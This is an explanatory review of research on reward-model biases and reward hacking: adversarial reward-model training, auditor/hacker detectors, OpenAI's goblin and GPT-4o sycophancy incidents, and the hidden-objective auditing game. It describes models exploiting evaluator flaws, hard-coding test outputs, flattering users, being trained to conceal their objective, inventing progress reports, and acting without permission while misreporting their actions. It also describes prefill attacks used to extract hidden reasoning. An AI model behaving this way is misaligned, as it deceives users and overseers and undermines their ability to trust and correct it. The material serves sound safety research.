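In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) use a second reward model to check the target model. They train a policy to write answers that the target model scores above average for the prompt but the second model scores very low. They keep an answer only if the two models' disagreement is far outside the normal range for ordinary answers.

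Disagreement is a useful sign of poor quality only when it is large. In a simulation that used a third model's score as the true reward, disagreement was almost uncorrelated with quality on ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 on answers from the adversarial policy.

Bukharin and colleagues searched for failures in three leading reward models of the time, the largest with 340 billion parameters. Human annotators, who did not know which method had produced each answer, confirmed 79 to 100% of the failures. One reward model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Failures found in one model rarely occurred in another.

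AI judges were less reliable than people at checking the failures. For one of the three reward models, people confirmed 83% of the failures, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. A search that used Llama 405B as its judge would have discarded most of these failures.

The team ran the retraining experiments on smaller reward models with 8 billion parameters. They paired each failing answer with an above-average ordinary one, added about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

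Policies trained on the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. In the simulation, their best performance was only slightly better, so the main benefit was a delay in reward hacking. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The whole process took about three times as much computing time as standard RLHF.

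Like BiasScope's levelling counts, this shows only that one search had stopped finding anything new. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss any bad answer that both reward models score highly. Such answers may be common, because reward models often learn from similar data.

The failures may also differ from those that ordinary training produces. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy in the simulation for three times the optimal number of steps, and its answers met their basic definition of a failure on only about 8% of prompts. Most of its answers were still good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. Learning to reject the adversarial answers evidently helped with reward hacking anyway, but a search for extreme failures may miss the milder biases that a policy is more likely to pick up.

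### Answers known by their author

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, train one policy on preference data and another on the same data with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. They treat an answer as good if the first policy wrote it and bad if the second did.

At each step, the policy then proposes several likely next words, and the method uses the reward model's score to help pick one. It steers the good policy towards low scores and the bad policy towards high ones, while keeping the text fluent. A new good answer counts as a failure if it scores below the original rejected answer, and a new bad answer counts as one if it scores above the original chosen answer.

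This method therefore also finds good answers that a reward model undervalues. That matters for biases such as the penalty on hedging, which can make a correct answer score below a wrong one. Pathmanathan and Huang compared the method with random edits and with prompts based on known attributes. Both could find overvalued bad answers but did poorly at finding undervalued good ones.

Which policy wrote an answer isn't a perfect guide to the answer's quality. Steering a good policy towards low scores may make its answers worse, in which case the low scores would be deserved. Pathmanathan and Huang checked the labels with GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, which confirmed most of them but may miss some flaws themselves. The method also relies on the preference data being correct, because the good policy will tend to learn any bias in it.

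Pathmanathan and Huang retrained the reward model once, using variants of the 5% of training pairs that it already separated most confidently, because earlier work suggested that these pairs have the most influence on what it learns. They then tested the new reward model on answers altered by adding padding or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. On average it lost less accuracy than the original, although it did slightly worse on capitalisation.

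On unaltered answers, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one data set and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each data set had 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to three and nine pairs, too few to distinguish from chance. Gemini rated policies trained with the new scores about as good as before or slightly less harmful.

Pathmanathan and Huang didn't search again after retraining the reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the retrained model had new failures. They don't claim to have found every failure, and they write that generating all possible failures could be intractable.

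### An auditor that reads the reward model's activations

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained to work alongside an unchanged reward model. The detector, a small network called the Auditor, uses the reward model's activations to estimate the probability that an answer is genuinely good. A policy called the Hacker learns to get high scores from the reward model without being detected by the Auditor.

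The Auditor needs examples of exploitation to learn from, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may really be good. Beigi and colleagues separate them using the preferred and rejected answers already in the data. The difference between those two answers' activations gives a direction that roughly stands for improvement. A Hacker answer is suspicious if it beats the preferred answer's score while moving in some other direction:

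suspicion = (1 − alignment) × excess reward.

Alignment is 1 if the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does, and 0 if the directions are unrelated. Excess reward is the Hacker's score minus the preferred answer's score, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 3 and the Hacker's answer 7, the excess reward is (7 − 3) / (3 − 1) = 2. The suspicion is then 0.2 if the alignment is 0.9, and 1.8 if the alignment is 0.1.

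This worked about as well as having labels. Auditors trained on the most suspicious answers reached an average AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.80 for Auditors trained on exploits confirmed by each task's own measure. However, the method still used some labels, because the team checked the examples of good answers against known results.

There are no separate rounds. The Hacker and the Auditor train together, and the Auditor keeps practising on old exploits that it found hard to detect, so that it doesn't forget them. When this contest ends, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on

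adjusted score = reward model's score × (Auditor's probability)^γ,

where γ is 2 or 3. In one test, good answers and exploits had nearly equal average scores, 0.91 and 0.89, but the Auditor's average probabilities were 0.89 and 0.21. With those averages and γ = 2, the adjusted scores would be 0.72 and 0.04. The formula assumes positive scores, since shrinking a negative score would raise it.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B in three separate experiments, on sycophancy, length and code. Gaming means passing visible tests by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. The fourth column shows results for Bukharin and colleagues' method. The fifth shows results when the team retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers without using the Auditor.

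| Measure | Before RLHF | Ordinary PPO | Two-model method | Retrained on Hacker's answers | With Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming of code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Hidden code tests passed | 31.6% | 37.1% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

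Retraining on failing answers helped a lot, but the Auditor did better on every measure. Beigi and colleagues attribute the gap to the retrained reward model being a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. The results fit that explanation, but the retrained model may instead never have learned to recognise all the Hacker's exploits. The Auditor is also fixed once the final policy starts training, so a policy could in principle learn to get around it too.

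This method leaves all of the reward model's weaknesses in place, and Beigi and colleagues report no point at which the Hacker stopped finding new ones. Even with the Auditor, the final policy gamed the code tests almost five times as often as it had before RLHF.

An Auditor trained on one kind of failure sometimes recognised another, as it would need to do to catch unknown biases. Auditors trained on either sycophancy or length detected the other with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer to or from code gaming was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62. Using an Auditor trained on length while training a policy on code reduced gaming from 61.3% to 51.6%, whereas using one trained on code reduced it to 19.6%. How well an Auditor handles an unknown failure therefore depends on how closely that failure resembles those the Auditor was trained on.

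Beigi and colleagues also expect the method to miss failures that move in the same direction as real improvements, and failures caused by faults in the preference data. For example, if annotators consistently favoured confident answers, the direction that represents improvement would partly represent confidence.

### Failing examples compared with named biases

Researchers can add a failing answer to the training data before they understand why it failed. A search that must first describe each weakness, like Wang and colleagues', may miss those that are hard to put into words.

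Without a description, though, it is hard to know how many weaknesses a set of examples covers. A thousand failing answers might all show the same problem. Bukharin and colleagues got their best policies with about 1,000 failing examples, and adding more made the policies worse. They suspect that the examples were too similar and that the reward model overfitted to them. Li and colleagues likewise found that the variety of failures in a judge's retraining data mattered more than the number of failures.

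Developers also can't easily tell what the evaluator has learned from the examples. In Bukharin and colleagues' pairs, the adversarial policy wrote every rejected answer and an ordinary policy wrote every preferred one. The reward model can therefore lower its loss by penalising any feature more common in the adversarial policy's answers, including harmless habits of style. With a known bias such as length, developers can build counterfactual pairs to check whether the fix was too weak or too strong. Here they would first have to read the failing answers and work out what they have in common. Pathmanathan and Huang similarly note that their method finds failures but not the reasons for them.

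A description of a bias is also easier to reuse than a set of failing answers. Anyone can test another reward model for a bias towards missing punctuation, even if the original failing answers have no effect on it.

Measuring the results of these methods still requires a list of what to test for. Pathmanathan and Huang tested four alterations they had chosen in advance, and Beigi and colleagues tested three well-known kinds of reward hacking. Neither team measured whether its policies became overconfident, the side effect that Lamparth and colleagues found with a length penalty, so bias substitution could have gone unnoticed.

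## ChatGPT's goblins: a bias found after release

From late 2025, ChatGPT mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, usually in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal the company had designed for another purpose. None of the lists of evaluator biases described so far includes a preference for mentions of goblins. OpenAI found this bias because people using its models noticed something odd.

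### From a stray word to a reward signal

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for both to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

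Testers could easily miss such a habit. If one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, someone who reads 200 answers has only an 18% chance of seeing the word, and a single mention looks like a harmless joke. ChatGPT's users together read far more answers than any team of testers, so some of them will see the word repeatedly.

GPT-5.4, released a few months later, used the words even more. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, forum user pants2 complained of seeing "goblin" in almost every conversation, in phrases such as "legal goblins". In *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), the language blogger Ace Linguist recalls writing earlier about ChatGPT's frequent use of "gremlin" and assuming it was deliberate.

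OpenAI investigated again and found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose a personality, which changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The Nerdy prompt described a playful, wise mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". By these figures, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

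The prompt explained some of this, but the word had also become more common from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal OpenAI had created to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because it gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the data sets examined.

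That percentage counts data sets, so it doesn't measure how large the bonus was. The outputs also weren't counterfactual pairs, so answers with goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful throughout, which the signal was meant to reward. Whether the signal favoured goblins or playfulness hardly matters for predicting the effect of training, because selection favours whatever high-scoring answers tend to contain, but it does matter for a repair. If goblins scored well only because they came with playful writing, training would still favour other playful tics after the word was penalised.

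### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in answers without it. To find out why, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned creatures during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions doubled from 8 to 16 per 100 Nerdy answers, they would also roughly double from 0.1 to 0.2 per 100 ordinary ones. The same network produces both kinds of answer, and the prompt is only part of its input, so training that makes a word more likely in one context can make it more likely in others.

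OpenAI also describes a feedback loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive tic.
3. The model uses the tic more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.
5. The model then produces the tic even more readily.

A made-up example shows how much reusing one model's answers to train the next can increase the rate of goblins. Suppose each round of reinforcement learning triples the odds that an answer contains a goblin, so a model that starts at 0.1% ends the round at 0.3%. If fine-tuning on its answers passes that rate on to the next model, four rounds bring it to 7.5%. If every new model started again from 0.1%, none would get past 0.3%.

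OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but the model still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. Both facts are consistent with the loop, but GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI knew the cause, so the training may also have included the faulty reward signal. OpenAI reports no experiment that separates the two explanations.

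The search through the fine-tuning data showed that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were verbal tics too, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The first check had understated the problem because it counted only the two words a researcher had happened to notice. A fix based on that check would have missed at least four other creatures.

### The repair and what happened next

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking, one version of the model, fell. Based on the figures above, this alone could have removed about two-thirds of ChatGPT's goblin mentions. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words. Removing the signal does more than penalising a word, because it also removes the reward for any other traits that came with the goblins. The filter is more like a fix for a single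 bias, since it can only remove data containing words that someone has identified.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's staff noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex. Jakub Pachocki, the company's lead researcher, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

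OpenAI therefore instructed Codex not to mention any of the six creatures, or any other animals, unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The developer Simon Willison (2026) posted the instruction's wording the day before OpenAI published its explanation. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that lets Codex users delete the prohibition.

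ChatGPT was still mentioning goblins as of 5 May. In TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026), a user describes a long conversation about a presentation, during which ChatGPT wrote lines such as "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin." This is one person's experience, and the Codex instruction may not have applied to that conversation. OpenAI does not appear to have published goblin rates for any model after GPT-5.5, so there is no good public evidence on whether the mentions stopped.

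There is also no evidence that another habit replaced it, although ChatGPT has had other odd habits since. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May, it promised "tighter and more to-the-point" answers. About four weeks later it released a new version because, according to an OpenAI research lead, the first was "too bullet pilled", which apparently meant that it used too many bullet points (Thurrott, *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*). In August, a journalist and several colleagues noticed that ChatGPT had started to swear without prompting (TechRadar, *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately*).

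No evidence connects either habit to the goblin repair. These models differed from their predecessors in many ways, any of which could be responsible. To test for bias substitution, OpenAI would have to compare models trained with and without the Nerdy signal.

### The GPT-4o rollback

An earlier failure at OpenAI was shorter but more serious. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Fortune described a screenshot in which the model enthusiastically encouraged someone who claimed to feel like "god" and a "prophet".

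By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A longer second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update combined several training changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One was an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

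OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new signal from thumbs ratings probably encouraged it. In a hypothetical case where the primary signal takes one point off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds two, the answer gains one point overall.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on thumbs signal | Net reward for flattery |
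|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 |

Training now encourages flattery instead of discouraging it, even though neither signal has become more biased. Someone who audited each signal separately would find the same biases before and after the update. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and published no experiment showing how much each change contributed.

### What the tests showed and what the testers sensed

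OpenAI's offline tests, which run a new model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and so did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the update. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and the update had been trained partly on that kind of feedback. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well on the test.

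The best warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch. Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

Unlike the goblins, sycophancy was already a well-known bias. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o, and the company explicitly discouraged it in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Its researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, so knowing about the bias didn't help.

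After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI had mostly used its existing tests for hallucination and deception to track progress, but from then on, problems with deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good.

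OpenAI has since cancelled at least one release over behaviour of this kind. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and would go ahead with tasks without asking permission. It is not clear whether the 2025 changes led to this decision, but they were meant to allow decisions like it.

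The new checks did not stop GPT-5.1, released about six months after the rollback, from overusing the word "goblin". A test for sycophancy can't detect the overuse of one word. In its March 2026 release announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, OpenAI still said that problems of tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks".

### Searching real conversations for faults

After release, a model is used in far more conversations than any test set, or any automated search of a reward model before training, can cover, which is how OpenAI found a bias that nobody had listed. But users encounter the fault first. The sycophantic GPT-4o was in use for up to five days, and OpenAI took months to trace the goblins, which were milder and easier to dismiss. In both cases OpenAI also depended on people noticing that something was wrong.

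*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an attempt at OpenAI to make this less dependent on luck. AI judges read past ChatGPT conversations, with the users' permission, and look for ones in which the user's mood got worse. Working without a preset list of faults, they then consider whether something ChatGPT did might be responsible, and group similar faults together.

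The judges found some problems that would be hard to anticipate. In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. In another, it ended almost every message with the same offer to continue, eight times in a row, until the user asked it to stop. Like the goblins, the offer was a problem only because ChatGPT kept repeating it.

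To check the method, Sheahan compared the faults the judges found in GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The differences matched what users and OpenAI had reported, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. This supports the method, although these differences were already known. More capable judges identified faults more accurately. GPT-5 was more accurate than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and o3 was more accurate than its predecessor, o1.

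A user's worsening mood is only a rough guide to violations of the Model Spec. Conversations that showed one were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation. If they made up 10% of all conversations, they would contain only 18% of the conversations with violations. The method can still discover a common fault from just a few examples, but it is likely to miss faults that users enjoy. Many people liked the sycophantic GPT-4o, at least at first, and OpenAI describes a single "little goblin" as potentially charming.

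Sheahan uses mood only to choose which conversations to inspect, not as a training target. Rewarding a model for keeping users cheerful would add an incentive to flatter them, and the flattery would make the conversations look healthy to the judges.

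## A model trained to please a flawed evaluator, and the teams that investigated it

Training had rewarded ChatGPT for answers that mentioned goblins, but a policy might also exploit a flaw in its evaluator without ever having been rewarded for it in training, if it has learned from another source what the evaluator favours. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model that does this. They then asked four teams of researchers, who knew nothing about the training, to find out what was wrong with the model.

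### Fifty-two invented biases

The researchers made up a list of 52 reward-model biases. According to the list, reward models give higher scores to:

- recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong
- numbers with a decimal place, as in "August has 31.0 days"
- stories that introduce their characters in alphabetical order
- answers that give a country's population in brackets whenever they mention the country.

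Most of the biases are harmless, but in one of them reward models penalise advice to see a doctor.

The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, in three stages:

1. **Documents.** Another Claude model wrote 522,670 documents that treated the biases as fact, including blog posts, paper abstracts and company memos. They drew on a fictional Oxford study that had supposedly discovered the biases and shown that users don't share them. Haiku trained on these documents.
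2. **Example answers.** The team told the resulting model to maximise its reward-model score and to plan each answer in private notes. They deleted the instruction and the notes, then trained the model on about 74,000 of the answers.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** An AI judge checked each new answer for the biases. Answers earned a reward for exploiting them and a large penalty for mentioning reward-model biases. A quarter of the prompts were attempts by another model to make Haiku reveal what it was doing.

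The documents described all 52 biases, but the example answers and the rewards covered only 47. Four of the five held-out biases favoured colour words in Spanish answers, compliments in Chinese answers, poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself, and advice to call 911 in discussions of law. The fifth penalised mentions of climate change in discussions of the environment.

One of the 47 biases favoured secrecy, because reward models supposedly give very low scores to answers that blame a model's behaviour on reward-model errors. Before reinforcement learning, the model discussed the biases in 39% of its replies to prompts designed to expose it. Afterwards, it did so in 3%.

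### Exploiting biases that training never rewarded

The exploitation rate is the share of answers that show a bias, out of those where the bias could apply. For the chocolate bias, this is the share of recipes that contain chocolate, which is above zero for any model.

| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
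| After the example answers | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The documents taught the model about the biases. Its average probability for the correct option on multiple-choice questions about the documents rose from 42% to 90%, but it exploited the biases about as often as before. Training it to exploit 47 of them then raised the rate at which it exploited the other five by 25 percentage points. That rise was larger than the one for the 47 trained biases, but five is a small sample, and those five may be easier to work into an answer.

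When Marks and colleagues repeated the later training without the documents, the held-out rate ended at 20%, so most of the rise depended on what the model had read. The rate also rose in a run that skipped the example answers, so the few examples that had used held-out biases by mistake can't explain the whole effect. Two other choices of held-out biases gave similar results. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a forum post about the experiment, points out that only the documents' claims about reward models connect the 52 behaviours.

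The team also tested biases that the model had never read about in training. They gave it several news articles and asked a question about one of them. Another article reported that reward models favour a particular feature, such as code blocks or the word "riveting". In control versions, that article attributed the same preference to a group such as mathematicians or physicists. The original Haiku and the document-trained model adopted the preference about equally often in both cases. After the later training, the model adopted it more often when the article was about reward models. This gap also grew somewhat in models that had never seen the documents, and the team could not explain why.

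Ordinary reward hacking can only build on features that the policy already writes now and then, but a policy that has learned what its evaluator likes can also use features it has never written. Developers who fixed the chocolate bias would remove the reward for one behaviour, but the model could keep exploiting the other biases and start exploiting new ones as it read about them. Checking which features training had rewarded would also miss the five held-out biases.

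### Four teams and one hidden cause

Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The sample included examples from the later stages of training and 4.5 million text sequences, about one in 10,000 of which came from the invented documents. A fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only send prompts and read the answers.

The teams first looked for anything worrying. The organisers then planned to point out one held-out behaviour, the extra verse about the poem, and ask what caused it and which other behaviours had the same cause. To win, a team had to attribute the verse to the model's knowledge of reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of the biases (at least 47). The times below show how long each team took to discover that the model had this knowledge.

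| Team | Access | Route | Elapsed hours | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Sparse-autoencoder feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Questioning, then sparse-autoencoder features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Questioning, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and answers only | Did not find the cause | 14+ | 70+ |

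The sparse autoencoders here broke down the model's own activations into features. One researcher solved the problem for Team 1 by giving the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." The researcher looked through almost 200 active features and found one that responded most strongly to the invented documents.

Team 2 first chatted with the model and listed its odd habits. One feature was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film. The team found more habits by examining similar features and questioning the model further. They then put a list of these habits into a prompt, and the eighth most active feature led them to the documents.

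Team 3 used a *prefill attack*, in which the investigator writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Their opening imitated private notes and ended with "I should remember not to mention". The team sampled hundreds of continuations, and some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for these terms when it found a document by luck, through the name Carlos Mendoza. The name appeared in two invented texts, and the model that wrote them tended to reuse it.

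Team 4 noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, but never discovered its knowledge of reward-model biases. They identified fewer than 15% of the biases, or at most seven. Unlike the other teams, they couldn't check the training data, so they couldn't rule out that someone had simply trained the model to show each odd habit.

The winning teams' near-complete lists are therefore weak evidence that investigators can find biases by studying a model's behaviour. Once these teams had found the documents, they could read the biases in them or ask the model to describe the Oxford study. The organisers had confirmed beforehand that the model could recite all 52 biases. The team that had to rely on behaviour alone missed most of them, despite working more than twice as many person-hours as any other team.

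Access to the data didn't guarantee success either. In a trial before the game, a researcher with the same access as Teams 1 and 2 investigated a prototype for nine hours without finding the cause. The differences between the teams' times are hard to interpret, because there were only four teams and they varied in size and experience.

The fastest solution may have been possible without sparse autoencoders. Marks and colleagues later used a small, separate model to rank the training documents by their similarity in meaning to Team 1's sentence, and an invented document came 20th. This search does not require access to the model under investigation. It usually failed when the query was an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe containing chocolate, because it returned other recipes. Sparse-autoencoder features could still lead from such an example to the documents about reward models.

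### An open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a similar model that anyone can download. They used the same documents but started from Llama 3.3 70B and replaced the later stages with DPO on pairs of answers in which one exploited more biases than the other. The model again learned to exploit held-out biases. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalised less well.

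Simple questioning worked even less well on this model than on the original. After further training in concealment, it almost never revealed its objective, even when an automated questioner already knew it or could write the start of the model's answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which tested the same model, reports that it never admitted to reward hacking when asked directly.

Sheshadri and colleagues also retried two less direct methods from the original study. One has the model write both sides of a conversation, because it was trained to be secretive only in its own answers. The other asks it to complete a text about an assistant with strange habits. These methods had revealed the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but the replication found rates near zero.

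The first result means little, because with 100 samples per method, a true rate of 1.2% would produce no revelations about 30% of the time. Chance can't explain the second result. Marks and colleagues had stopped their concealment training early for technical reasons, which may explain some of the difference.

Methods that used more than the model's answers had more success. Sheshadri and colleagues examined the model with a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the ordinary Llama model. One feature was active both when the model exploited various biases and when it read the invented documents. But this feature also responded to chemistry and other technical topics. The team ran no new auditing game, so it is unclear whether an investigator would have recognised the feature's importance.

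*Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that compares the model's word probabilities with those of the model it came from. The words whose probabilities changed most were related to at least a third of the 52 biases, more than Team 4 found by questioning the original model. With Spanish text, these words included colour words, which correspond to a held-out bias. However, the researchers matched the words to a list of biases they already had, and an investigator without that list would have to guess why a word had become more likely.

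### Automated investigators

Researchers can measure how often an AI agent succeeds at the game because it can start afresh each time, whereas a human team can play only once before it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that could question the original model, search its training data and inspect sparse-autoencoder features. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Individual agents tended to fixate on an early theory, but combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may be too high because Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent.

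In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could succeed without the training data. Their tool uses two copies of the model under investigation. One turns the model's activations at a given word into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction.

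Agents with this tool found the root cause in 12 to 15% of runs without any training data, compared with less than 3% without the tool, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the tool described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. These descriptions can be wrong, so the agent had to check them against other evidence.

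The tool mainly helped agents connect odd habits they had already seen to a common cause. It did not significantly increase the number of individual biases they found. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text, without the invented documents, did not reliably help.

Agents sometimes did worse when they had more data to search. Those that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, did better than those that could search everything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that agents with access to everything searched mainly the data from later stages of training, because they expected the fault to come from there.

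### How much the documents helped

Every success in the game depended in some way on text that stated the model's secret. Three teams found the training documents that stated it. The tool in the 2026 test was not trained on those documents directly, but it started as a copy of a model that was. Real training data may contain no such explanation, and OpenAI's staff had none when they traced the source of the goblins.

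Later work supports the suspicion that training a model on explicit documents makes it easier to investigate. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or invented citations. Some learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations. Among models given the milder of two kinds of concealment training, tools that read activations raised an investigating agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those trained on documents, but made almost no difference on those trained on conversations.

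Investigators uncovered the planted behaviour in an average of 51.3% of runs for the easiest group, models trained on documents with the milder concealment training. They did so in 22.2% of runs for models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise reports that the training method strongly affects how easily auditing tools can detect a planted behaviour.

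The experiment also doesn't show that policies discover unnamed biases by themselves, because the researchers chose all 52, described them in text and rewarded the model for exploiting most of them. Real reward models penalise these behaviours, so the team had to simulate one that rewarded them. Testing a real reward model therefore couldn't have predicted this policy's behaviour, which depended on the text about evaluators it was trained on.

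Research on real evaluator biases is public, so future models may well be trained on it. No one has tested whether that would lead them to exploit those biases. In this experiment, the documents alone had little effect, and the model began to act on them only after training had rewarded it for exploiting some of the biases they described.

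## Training reward models against biases nobody has named

Developers can apply a single-bias fix only after someone has named the bias. Adversarial training doesn't require a named bias, but it does require bad answers that the evaluator scored too high. Other methods require neither and instead change how a reward model learns, so that it relies less on irrelevant features in general.

Each method relies on an assumption about how irrelevant features differ from quality, instead of a list of known biases. For example, one assumes that irrelevant features don't depend on the prompt, and another that they vary from one training run to the next. A method can miss a bias that doesn't fit its assumption. Most of these methods date from 2023 and 2024, and other researchers later ran some of the most informative tests.

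### Combining the scores of several reward models

An *ensemble* scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, on the assumption that different models make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their 25 reward models often disagreed about which summary was best, and they tried several ways of combining five of them. In this made-up example, both answers are bad.

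| Who overrates the answer | Five scores | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | −1, −1, −1, −1, 4 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| All five | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Every formula reduces the damage from a mistake that one model makes alone. None helps when all five make the same mistake.

Ensembles also needed a change to the training loss. Preference data don't determine the overall level of a reward model's scores. One model in an ensemble might therefore score the answers to a prompt around 0 and another around 100, which would make the median meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each training pair near zero.

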